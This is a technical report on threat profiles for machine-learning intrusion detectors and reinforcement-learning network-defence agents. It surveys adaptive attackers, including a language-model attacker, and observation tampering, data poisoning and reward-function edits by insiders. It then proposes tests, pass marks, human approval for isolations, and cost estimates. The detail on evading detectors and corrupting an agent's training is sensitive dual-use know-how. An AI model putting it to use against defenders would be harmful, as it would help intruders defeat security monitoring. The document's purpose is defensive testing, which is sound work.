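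FOE-Dreamer, the agent that Du and Kiekintveld trained, also faced two scripted intruders, the cautious one that withdraws from decoys and another that tolerates suspicious signs if the target looks valuable. After three days of training on one graphics processor, the agent's losses were about half those of two standard algorithms given the same amount of compute. This result is useful evidence about sample efficiency on real software, because earlier agents often needed millions of simulator interactions.

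The result has little bearing on the other two profiles because Du and Kiekintveld exclude opponents that learn from the deployed agent, insiders whose actions look the same as authorised work, and attacks on the agent's learned components, such as model theft and poisoning.

Two features of FOE-Dreamer are worth testing against an adaptive opponent. The agent infers which type of intruder it faces and plans accordingly, so an intruder might pretend to be cautious until the agent relies on decoys, and then ignore them. The agent also does most of its learning inside a learned model of the network. If someone corrupts the experience used to build that model, the errors could affect all the simulated attacks the agent practises on.

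### An opponent that practises on the agent

Meijer trained a response agent for four million steps against the two CAGE scripts, froze its policy, and then trained an attacker against it by reinforcement learning for two million steps. The attacker was limited to the same kinds of action as the scripts, in any order, and could not read the agent's parameters or alter its observations. The table gives the results over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

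| Intruder | Agent's average return | Episodes with full access to the critical server | Episodes in which the agent kept the server running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring script | −27.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Direct script | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

When Meijer extended the episodes to 150 steps, the agent kept the server running in only 49.4 percent of them.

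The attacker sometimes appeared to retreat. To avoid losing a machine close to the server, it would raise its privileges again on an ordinary user's machine that it had captured earlier. The agent turned to that machine, which gave the attacker another step to advance. The attacker also reached the server from several different machines, while the scripts always used the same one.

Practice against this particular agent mattered. An earlier version of the attacker, trained only against an agent that watched and did nothing, never got beyond the first part of the network when it faced the real agent. Meijer thinks the agent's decoys were the likely reason, so some of the later improvement may have come from learning to cope with decoys rather than from deception. Meijer also found it hard to tell whether an odd move was a trick or a sign of incomplete training.

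Two million steps is about 20,000 full episodes, far more than anyone could attempt on a live network. Meijer's threat model fits a commercial product that an attacker can also buy and practise on. An organisation that trains its own agent and keeps it private faces a much weaker attacker, unless someone leaks a copy.

*TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects with a different kind of attacker. One language model summarises the records of past attacks, a second proposes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into a program that runs in the simulator. Only the second model, which is small at seven billion parameters, learns from the results. The researchers trained a separate version of it for each response agent.

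In CAGE 4, Trident attacked four agents and lowered their returns by an average of 628 percent:

| Response agent | Return against the standard script | Return against Trident | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | −202 | −2,084 | 930% |
| Hierarchical, coordinated by expert rules | −133 | −850 | 541% |
| Hierarchical, with a learned coordinator | −941 | −2,242 | 138% |
| Separate agents, each with its own observations | −171 | −1,717 | 903% |

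In another simulator, CyberWheel, the agent's return fell from 4,575 to 36. Trident's programs there learned to abandon a target after repeated failures, which helped them avoid decoys. A more conventional reinforcement-learning attacker pushed the return slightly further down in CyberWheel, to −66, but was far weaker on average in CAGE 4. Masukawa and colleagues say their trained model surpassed "frontier-scale models", but they compared it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

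### What a 628 percent fall means

The percentages come from dividing the fall in return by the size of the original return:

(R_before − R_after) / |R_before|

For the graph-network agent this is 1,881 / 202, or 930 percent. A fall of 100 percent from a negative return means the loss has doubled, so a fall of 628 percent means the loss is a little over seven times as large. This increase doesn't mean the attacker compromised seven times as many machines.

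The average weights each agent's percentage equally, which gives more influence to agents that started with small losses. Adding the four returns together before calculating the percentage gives a fall of 376 percent. The agent with the learned coordinator had by far the smallest percentage fall, but it lost another 1,301 points, compared with 717 for its expert-rule counterpart.

A percentage change also depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. If the simulator added 1,000 points to every episode, the graph-network agent's return would fall from 798 to −1,084, or by 236 percent, even though the events on the network would be the same. For the same reason, the 99 percent fall in CyberWheel, where returns start positive, is not comparable with the CAGE 4 figures.

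In their audit of CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues reran two of its best-known agents, the graph-network design and the hierarchical one with expert rules. The hierarchical agent averaged −131.3, close to the −132.6 that Masukawa and colleagues used as their baseline, so that baseline seems sound.

Random variation cannot explain Trident's results either. The standard evaluation fixes the simulator's random choices but not the agent's, and two identical copies of the graph-network agent differed by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 episodes, whereas Trident's smallest effect was 717 points. The variation is a serious problem for the leaderboard, though, because its top two entries are 4.65 points apart.

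The audit raises doubts about what the points measure. The simulator deducts one point whenever an agent issues a command to restore a machine, but the reward tables in the official documentation omit this penalty. The penalty accounted for 41.4 percent of the graph-network agent's loss in the standard test. The simulator also ignores any command sent to an agent that is still busy, but it deducts the point for a restore command anyway. The hierarchical agent normally avoids this by checking whether it is busy. With the check switched off, it lost another 146 points per episode, more than doubling its loss, even though every action carried out on the network stayed the same.

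For the audit's most important test, Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker by hand, using no learning and no language model. They used Trident's strategy format and changed the standard script's priorities so that it gained full control of machines sooner and spent more time damaging services on them. The hierarchical agent's return fell from −136 to −843, almost exactly its return against Trident. The graph-network agent's return fell from −187 to −1,116, about half the loss that Trident caused for an agent of the same design.

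Much of Trident's effect may therefore come from the weakness of the standard script, which spends a lot of time exploring when it could be doing damage. The agents performed badly against a determined intruder, and a team should take that seriously. But a large fall in return doesn't show that the attacker misled the agent, or that learning made the agent unusually fragile. To test either explanation, researchers would need to run the same attacks against a fixed playbook with the same observations.

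The audit's partial comparison implies that a defender following a simple rule, and knowing exactly which machines the intruder controlled, would have lost only about 275 points to the hand-written attacker. Most of the damage was avoidable in principle, but no real defender has that knowledge.

### An insider in the training loop

An early experiment shows that a few false readings can ruin a policy. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) trained agents to protect a critical server in an emulated network of 100 machines. The agents could isolate or reconnect machines, or move the server.

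The attacker tampered with the agent's observations during training. In the strongest version, it could see about half the network and falsify up to four readings per step, two to make clean machines look compromised and two to make compromised machines look clean. It could tamper with readings from only ten machines. The attacker had no access to the agent's model, so it trained a surrogate on the part of the network it could see and used the surrogate to choose the false readings that made the agent's best action look least attractive. In almost all trials with this version, the trained agent let the intruder take over the server.

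The attack worked on agents trained with two different algorithms, and Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is not an effective defence. Their black-box attacker had write access to the training observations, however, and learned which machines were worth falsifying from earlier runs without limits. It therefore resembles an insider more than an outsider, although someone who captured a few sensors could perhaps manage a weaker version of the attack.

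An insider who can edit the reward function may not need false readings. In the isolation example, increasing the penalty for isolating a machine from 5 to 50 raises the threshold from 5 to 50 percent, so the agent leaves a machine connected even if it is 40 percent likely to be infected. Lowering the penalty to 0.5 makes the agent isolate any machine more than 0.5 percent likely to be infected. Either change affects a single number, and the insider could defend it as tuning.

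Design choices made in good faith show how much the reward matters. An early version of Meijer's agent spent nearly half its actions restoring machines, even when the attacker had no privileged access to them. Meijer raised the penalty for a restore from 1 to 5 to discourage this. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a badly chosen reward that leads an agent to lock every account on a network. Such an agent can earn a high return, so training results alone aren't enough to detect the problem.

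A dishonest change to a simulator could also go unnoticed for a long time. Rice and colleagues found that the graph-network agent's training program generated 25 episodes for each update but learned from only five of them, and that it trained on a single network layout. These look like ordinary mistakes, and nobody had reported them even though the code was public. An insider's private simulator would probably get less scrutiny.

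An insider who can only read the policy can test it in private to find out which alerts lead to isolation and which the agent ignores. They can also give an outsider a copy to practise on, which turns a weak adaptive opponent into the kind used in Meijer's tests.

### The required response

The team should first limit what the agent can do, since a limit works even when nobody notices the deception. In the isolation example, allowing at most three isolations at a time cuts the needless disruption from 50 units to 15. But an attacker could trick the agent into isolating three clean machines and then attack a fourth. When the agent reaches its limit, it should therefore ask a person for permission to isolate more machines, while it continues with harmless actions such as extra logging. Isolations should expire unless someone renews them, and the agent should need approval to isolate some machines,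 such as a hospital's medication server.

Human approval suits actions that are disruptive and hard to reverse, but it is too slow for everything else. FOE-Dreamer's agent makes a decision every five seconds, so waiting five minutes for an answer would take up 60 of the 100 decisions in an episode. The person also needs evidence from outside the agent's observations, or the attacker may deceive both with the same false alerts.

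Rice and colleagues tested outside intervention with a scripted supervisor rather than a person. The supervisor knew which machines the intruder controlled and ordered the agents to restore them. When it sent orders without checking whether an agent was busy, the graph-network agent carried out 60.5 percent of them and the hierarchical agent 35.8 percent. When it waited until the agent was free, the agents carried out about 99 percent. Against the hand-written attacker, waiting improved returns by 173 points for the graph-network agent and 316 for the hierarchical one. When it waited, the supervisor recovered 67 percent of the extra loss this attacker had caused the graph-network agent and 59 percent of the extra loss for the hierarchical one.

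A human supervisor would know less than the all-knowing supervisor and recover less. Against the standard script, even the all-knowing supervisor brought little or no clear improvement. An override must either take effect or visibly fail, because the CAGE 4 record lists an ignored order as "sleep" and a person watching it could easily believe the agent had chosen to do nothing.

Training should include opponents that adapt, but the benefit for network defence is still unmeasured. Masukawa and colleagues suggest training attackers and response agents against each other in turn, but leave this for future work. Meijer cites research on simulated robot games in which training an agent against one adversarial opponent made the agent harder for that opponent to beat. However, a new opponent could find another weakness. The team should therefore keep some opponents out of training and use them only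 for tests.

Checks on observations have better evidence behind them. Han and colleagues tried to undo the tampering during training. For each observation, their method searches for the few readings whose reversal would make the agent's preferred action look most valuable, then trains on the corrected version. It reduced the share of trials in which the intruder took over the server from almost 100 percent to less than 30 percent on average. It also worked when the defender misjudged the number of false readings. When there was no attack, most agents still learned the best policy. The main drawback is that the method is slow, because the search considers every machine at every training step. A production system can also compare sources directly, for example by checking whether the switch recorded the traffic listed in a workstation's log.

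Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee. One of them, policy smoothing, adds random noise of size σ to the agent's observations over many runs. Suppose the agent reaches a certain return with probability at least P in those runs. If an attacker's changes to the observations over the whole episode have a total size of at most τ, the probability cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With P = 0.95 and τ = σ, the guarantee is 74 percent. With τ = 2σ it is only 36 percent. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker who spreads the changes evenly over 100 steps can alter each observation by only a tenth of τ.

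Wang and colleagues developed a training method that raises the guaranteed average return to up to twice that of earlier methods, but they did not test it on network defence. The guarantee also covers only false readings. Meijer's attacker produced true readings by breaking into machines, so smoothing would provide no guarantee against it.

To protect the training environment, the team should treat the reward function and the simulator as security-critical code, with the same approvals and signatures as a detection model. It should also record the agent's requested action, the network's response and the reward calculation at every step. Someone outside the training team can then recompute the rewards for a fixed set of episodes after each change. If the same actions earn a different reward, the team should find out why before it trains another policy. This check would catch an edited isolation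 penalty, but not a simulator that omits one kind of attack, so the reviewer should also check which attacks the agent has trained against.

The agent also needs a safe fallback for when its observations contradict one another, it reaches an action limit or it stops responding. A fixed playbook is the obvious choice because staff can read its rules and predict what it will do. The playbook should use sensors and commands that the agent cannot change. An attacker may trigger the fallback on purpose if the playbook is easier to beat than the agent, so the team should test both against the same opponents. Doing nothing is a safe fallback only where a missed intrusion does less harm than an interruption, and isolating everything is safe only where it does more.

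## Turning the profiles into tests and required responses

A profile entry such as "few or no useful queries" is too vague to test, because it could mean no trials or five. A test must specify the attacker's starting access and budget, what the attacker must achieve, the defender's pass mark, and the action to take if the defender fails. The team should agree on all of these before the test begins, since people who have seen a bad result may be tempted to lower the pass mark.

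### Tests for the example network

All the thresholds in this table are illustrative. A hospital and a software company could reasonably choose very different ones.

| Attacker and target | Starting access | Budget | The attacker succeeds if | Pass mark | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie, ensemble | The internet only | Two days; ten public tools, unchanged, in every mode | An attack finishes without an alert | Alerts on at least 95% of runs for each tool and mode; at most 500 false alerts a day | Add a signature, feature or rate limit before release |
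| Evasive attacker, ensemble | One captured workstation and an outside server; no view of alerts | Four weeks; a surrogate; 100 different disguised file copies | One gigabyte leaves within a day without an alert | At most 4 of 100 copies succeed | Delay release; add a data source that the disguises don't affect |
| Insider who can read, ensemble | The same, plus copies of the models, thresholds and combination rule | Two weeks of private searching; 100 disguised file copies | One gigabyte leaves within a day without an alert | At most 20 of 100 copies succeed | Restrict read access; strengthen monitoring on workstations |
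| Insider who can write, ensemble | An analyst's login on a separate copy of the system | Ten attempts, each with up to 500 false labels | A model trained on the false labels wins approval for release | Reviewers stop all ten | Stop retraining; restore clean data and the last clean model |
| Scripted intruder, response agent | One captured workstation on a test network | 1,000 episodes | The intruder controls the critical server, or the agent isolates it needlessly | At most 1% of episodes | Use the fixed playbook instead |
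| Adaptive opponent, response agent | The same, plus a copy of the agent | Two million practice steps, then 1,000 episodes | The intruder controls the critical server, or the agent isolates it needlessly | At most 5% of episodes, and no more than against the playbook | Require approval for isolations; retrain, then test with a new opponent |
| Insider, response agent | Write access to a separate copy of the reward function and simulator | Ten dishonest changes | A policy trained with the change wins approval for release | Reviewers stop all ten | Restore the last approved policy and training code |

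The limit of 500 false alerts is based on how much time analysts have to check them. At one minute each, 500 alerts take a little over eight hours, or one person's working day.

The pass mark for the evasive-attacker test allows for chance. Suppose the organisation accepts a true success rate of up to 10 percent. A system exactly at that limit would let through four or fewer of 100 independent attempts only about 2 percent of the time, so four successes are good evidence that the true rate is lower. Ten would leave real doubt about whether the rate is within the limit. The attempts must also differ substantially, because a hundred file copies with slightly different delays are closer to one attempt than to 100.

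Ten attempts are too few to prove that a review process works. Reviewers who miss one dishonest change in four would still stop all ten about 6 percent of the time. More attempts would take more of the reviewers' time, so the team may prefer to repeat a small exercise every year. A senior manager should know about each exercise in advance, but the reviewers should not know which changes are dishonest. The planted data must stay on the separate copy, where nobody can release it by accident.

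A scripted intruder has to be specific enough for another team to reproduce. Du and Kiekintveld's experiment uses two intruders, one cautious and one tolerant, that run the same three yes-or-no checks for decoys. They compare a service's greeting with the one a real service would send, try a discovered password once, and look for signs of normal use on a newly captured machine. They differ only in how they act on a suspicious result.

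The response agent needs both a scripted and an adaptive test. Meijer's agent would have passed the scripted test and failed the adaptive one if judged only on control of the critical server.

### Why one robustness score is not enough

Researchers often summarise a model's resistance to attack as its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still labels correctly after an attacker has changed each one by up to a fixed amount. After examining deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) argued in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that this fixed limit wrongly assumes a fixed attacker, when real attackers adapt to the defence and find inputs its designers never imagined. Much of their evidence concerns image recognition, but the argument applies equally to a NIDS.

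Robust accuracy also leaves out much of what the three profiles cover. A script kiddie does not try to disguise the input, and an insider may change the labels or the combination rule instead. Evtimov and colleagues often found weaknesses in the program logic that combined several models' outputs, and more accurate models would not have fixed those weaknesses.

Averaging the results of separate tests can hide which defence is weak. An organisation that detects 99 percent of ordinary attacks and 90 percent of disguised ones, but whose reviewers stop none of the dishonest changes, averages 63 percent. So does an organisation that scores 63 percent on all three tests. The first urgently needs better reviews, while the second needs better reviews and better detectors.

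A detector can pass a white-box test while missing almost every ordinary attack, because many such tests count only the attacks that the detector caught before anyone altered them. Suppose a detector catches 20 of 1,000 unaltered attacks, and the white-box attacker fails to disguise any of those 20. The attack success rate is zero, although the detector missed the other 980 attacks. The detection rate of Isidoro Román's boosted trees was about as low against unfamiliar tools. A detector that flags all traffic would also pass, because no disguise could make it label an attack benign.

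Making a model harder to evade can make its ordinary detection worse. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a presentation for NIST, Vassilev (2025) warns that organisations cannot maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time and so have to set priorities. The team should therefore repeat the script kiddie test after any change meant to stop the other two attackers.

Evtimov and colleagues prefer to measure how much effort an attack takes. In their tests, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the software and models. Testers of a NIDS should record each failed attempt and the alerts it raised, because an evasion that succeeds on the fortieth attempt is much less worrying if analysts would have isolated the workstation after the third.

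### Ranking the profiles by expected loss

A team with a limited budget also has to decide which failures to fix first. One way is to estimate the expected yearly loss from each attacker:

expected loss = attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success

The figures in this example are invented.

| Attacker | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
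|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie | 200 | 1% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Evasive attacker | 4 | 30% | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Insider | 0.02 | 80% | $5 million | $80,000 |
| Insider, ten times as often | 0.2 | 80% | $5 million | $800,000 |

At the lower insider rate of one attempt every 50 years, the evasive attacker costs the most and the insider comes second. At one attempt every five years, the insider costs more than three times as much as the evasive attacker. The two cost the same at 0.06 insider attempts a year, or about one every 17 years.

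A company can't tell from its own history which insider rate is right. If attempts occur independently at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The probability of ten years without an attempt is 82 percent at the lower rate and 14 percent at the higher one, so such a record is compatible with either. The company would need about 50 years without an attempt to rule out a rate of 0.06 per year with 95 percent confidence. Even then, it could have missed attempts, because hidden triggers are designed to escape notice.

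Fifty similar companies could collect the same amount of evidence in a year by pooling their records. But companies have little reason to publicise an insider attack, and the rate of such attacks at a firm with two model engineers may differ greatly from the rate at a vendor with 200.

The team can make some decisions without knowing the rate of insider attempts. Suppose that requiring a second person's approval costs $30,000 a year and cuts the insider's probability of success from 80 to 20 percent. The control saves $60,000 a year at the lower rate and $600,000 at the higher one. It pays for itself if insiders make at least one attempt per century.

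The script kiddie's attempt rate is easier to estimate because many of the attempts appear in logs, but it can change quickly. If AI agents raised the number of attempts from 200 to 2,000, the expected loss would rise to $400,000, above the evasive attacker's $240,000, even if the attackers' chances of success stayed the same.

Tests help estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, though testing the NIDS alone overstates it if other defences might stop the intruder. The formula can also suggest a pass mark. Suppose the evasive attacker makes four attempts a year and each success would lose the organisation $200,000. If the organisation can tolerate an expected loss of $80,000 a year, it can accept a success rate of 10 percent, the limit assumed in the evasion test.

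Expected loss is a poor guide to rare but very large losses. The insider's $80,000 a year represents a small chance of losing $5 million, which might bankrupt a small company. The team should therefore report the largest plausible loss separately. Where the attempt rate is uncertain, it should give the expected loss as a range, such as "$80,000 to $800,000", which will be more informative to senior managers than a single figure. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how such entries in a technology risk register can feed into a risk profile for the whole organisation.

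### What practitioners report

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. About one in seven worked for a cybersecurity company. The researchers asked respondents what access people outside their companies had to their AI systems, and compared the answers with the access that published attacks assume.

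Only 4.1 percent of respondents described a system that outsiders could both inspect and send inputs to, as a white-box evasion attack requires. About a third (34.6 percent) described a system that met the conditions for black-box evasion. Training data was open to outsiders for 6.6 percent of respondents and closed for 71.6 percent. The rest gave other answers or none.

Of the respondents, 36.5 percent allowed outsiders no queries, about 16 percent allowed fewer than 100, and another 16 percent allowed an unlimited number. Only 4.8 percent reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the black-box evasion studies in the comparison needed a number of queries in that range. A NIDS team that sets a query budget should therefore work out how many responses its own system reveals instead of copying a number from a research paper.

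Grosse and colleagues also criticise poisoning research for assuming that attackers control too much of the training data. Of the 16 studies they discuss, 13 altered between 10 and 30 percent of the data. The criticism is fair for those studies, which mostly concern images, but it doesn't apply to the flow-based backdoors planted by Severi and colleagues and by Spelter and colleagues, which used 1 percent of the data or much less.

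The survey gives little information about insiders because its main figures describe outsiders' access. It also does not show how often attacks happen or succeed. The 4.1 percent represents about eleven people, and a quarter of respondents left at least one of the main access questions unanswered. The survey covers AI systems of every kind and relies on respondents to know who can access them. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated it, so its percentages may be out of date.

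Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no statistically significant relationship with the access they gave outsiders, which is a reason not to rely on a team's expertise. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may matter more.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2022 case involving a commercial phishing-website detector built from an ensemble of image classifiers. Attackers altered brand logos by hand and fooled the model that looked for imitated brands, but other parts of the system flagged the sites. The case supports testing simple disguises against the whole ensemble. It can't show how often such ensembles fail, since sites that fooled every member would have been much harder to find.

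Another entry shows that an outsider can have an insider's access. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software that misconfiguration had exposed to the internet. About 70 percent allowed anyone to change their contents, and the stores held over 1,000 different AI models. A team should check for such exposure before it assumes that only staff can replace a model.

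### What official guidance asks

US guidance for organisations that deploy predictive models, including detectors, is still in draft. NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems through extra guidance called overlays. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), was renamed in October after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The latest document it lists for predictive models is an outline from January, although NIST had planned a public draft by mid-year.

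In that outline, NIST (2026) asks organisations to:

- give people, software services and AI agents only the access they need, and consider a separate identity for each training pipeline and monitoring agent;
- analyse the effects of configuration changes, because even minor ones can significantly alter a model's behaviour;
- keep their understanding of threats up to date from development to deployment, including for products bought from a vendor;
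- set quality metrics, which can include resistance to known attacks, and hold back models that don't meet them.

The last item amounts to a pass mark and an action to take on failure, but NIST leaves each organisation to set the numbers. NIST also lists penetration testing and fail-safe procedures as candidates for the overlay, but does not yet explain how to apply them to predictive models.

The outline's two examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. An earlier plan included a model that identifies malicious activity, according to Abaya, writing for the consultancy Pellera. Without that example, a NIDS team has to work out how to adapt the advice to intrusion detection. The overlays are optional, and NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them.

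MITRE's catalogue is more useful for choosing attacks to test. MITRE D3FEND's *Evade AI Model* mentions evasion of AI-based malware detection and network scanning. Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence behind each technique in the catalogue (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, and "Realized", the highest grade, means that attackers have used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 edition, training-data poisoning and the use of public attack libraries are both graded "Realized".

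These grades can mislead a NIDS team because MITRE gives each technique one grade across predictive, generative and agentic AI. An incident with a chatbot could raise the grade of an attack that nobody has used on a NIDS, so the team should check the incidents behind a grade before relying on it. The grades also don't include the yearly attempt rates needed for the loss calculation.

MITRE recommends ensembles because an attack that evades one family of models may fail against another, in wording that PromptRiskDB republishes. This is a sensible starting point, but Alatawi's ensembles let through more than half of the altered flows, so using an ensemble shouldn't count as passing the evasion test.

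MITRE is also developing software that imitates attacks on AI systems so that defenders can run tests themselves. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the first scenarios include hidden instructions sent to company chatbots, and that the catalogue is now updated monthly. A NIDS team will probably have to build its own traffic tests for now, but it can check the updates for new incidents.

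Official advice on responding to an attack on a model is also incomplete. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) lists an update to the agency's general incident-response guidelines as future work. A team should write its own steps for withdrawing a model and restoring its training data, and rehearse them before an incident.

### Events that should reopen a profile

A profile can become wrong overnight, even if the attackers haven't changed. These events should prompt the team to review it:

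| Event | What may change in the profile | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A new data source | Which features outsiders can alter; which staff can change the data | List who controls the source, then repeat the evasion and poisoning tests |
| Retraining | The model's weaknesses; whether poisoned data has entered it | Repeat the ordinary and evasion tests before release |
| A leaked model | An outsider may now have white-box knowledge | Repeat the read-access test and prepare a replacement |
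| A departing employee | Access should end, but knowledge remains | Close accounts, change shared passwords and review recent changes to labels and settings |
| Automatic blocking | Outsiders gain feedback; false alarms now interrupt users | Repeat the evasion test with live trials and measure wrongful blocks |

NIST recommends scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at regular intervals. The team has to define "significant", and could do so by running every new version on the same 10,000 recorded flows and ordering a full review if more than ten verdicts change. That threshold is illustrative too, and the team should add a few critical attacks for which even one changed verdict triggers a review.

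If a system retrains every day, the team can't run a four-week evasion test on each new model. Instead, it can store altered packets from earlier tests, replay them automatically against each new model, and run the full test twice a year. The replay shows whether an old weakness has returned, but it can't reveal weaknesses to alterations that nobody has tried.

Automatic blocking calls for a new evasion test, even when the models stay the same, because blocking gives the attacker feedback that the test in the table does not. The new test should allow at least ten live trials per flow, the most that NetMasquerade needed, and record whether analysts notice them. If the response agent will do the blocking, the team should also repeat the agent's tests.

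The model team may not hear about some of these events. An analyst's resignation normally goes to the personnel department, and a network engineer may switch on blocking without asking the team. The organisation should add a review of the profiles to its checklists for departures and network changes, and name someone who can delay a release until the tests are complete.
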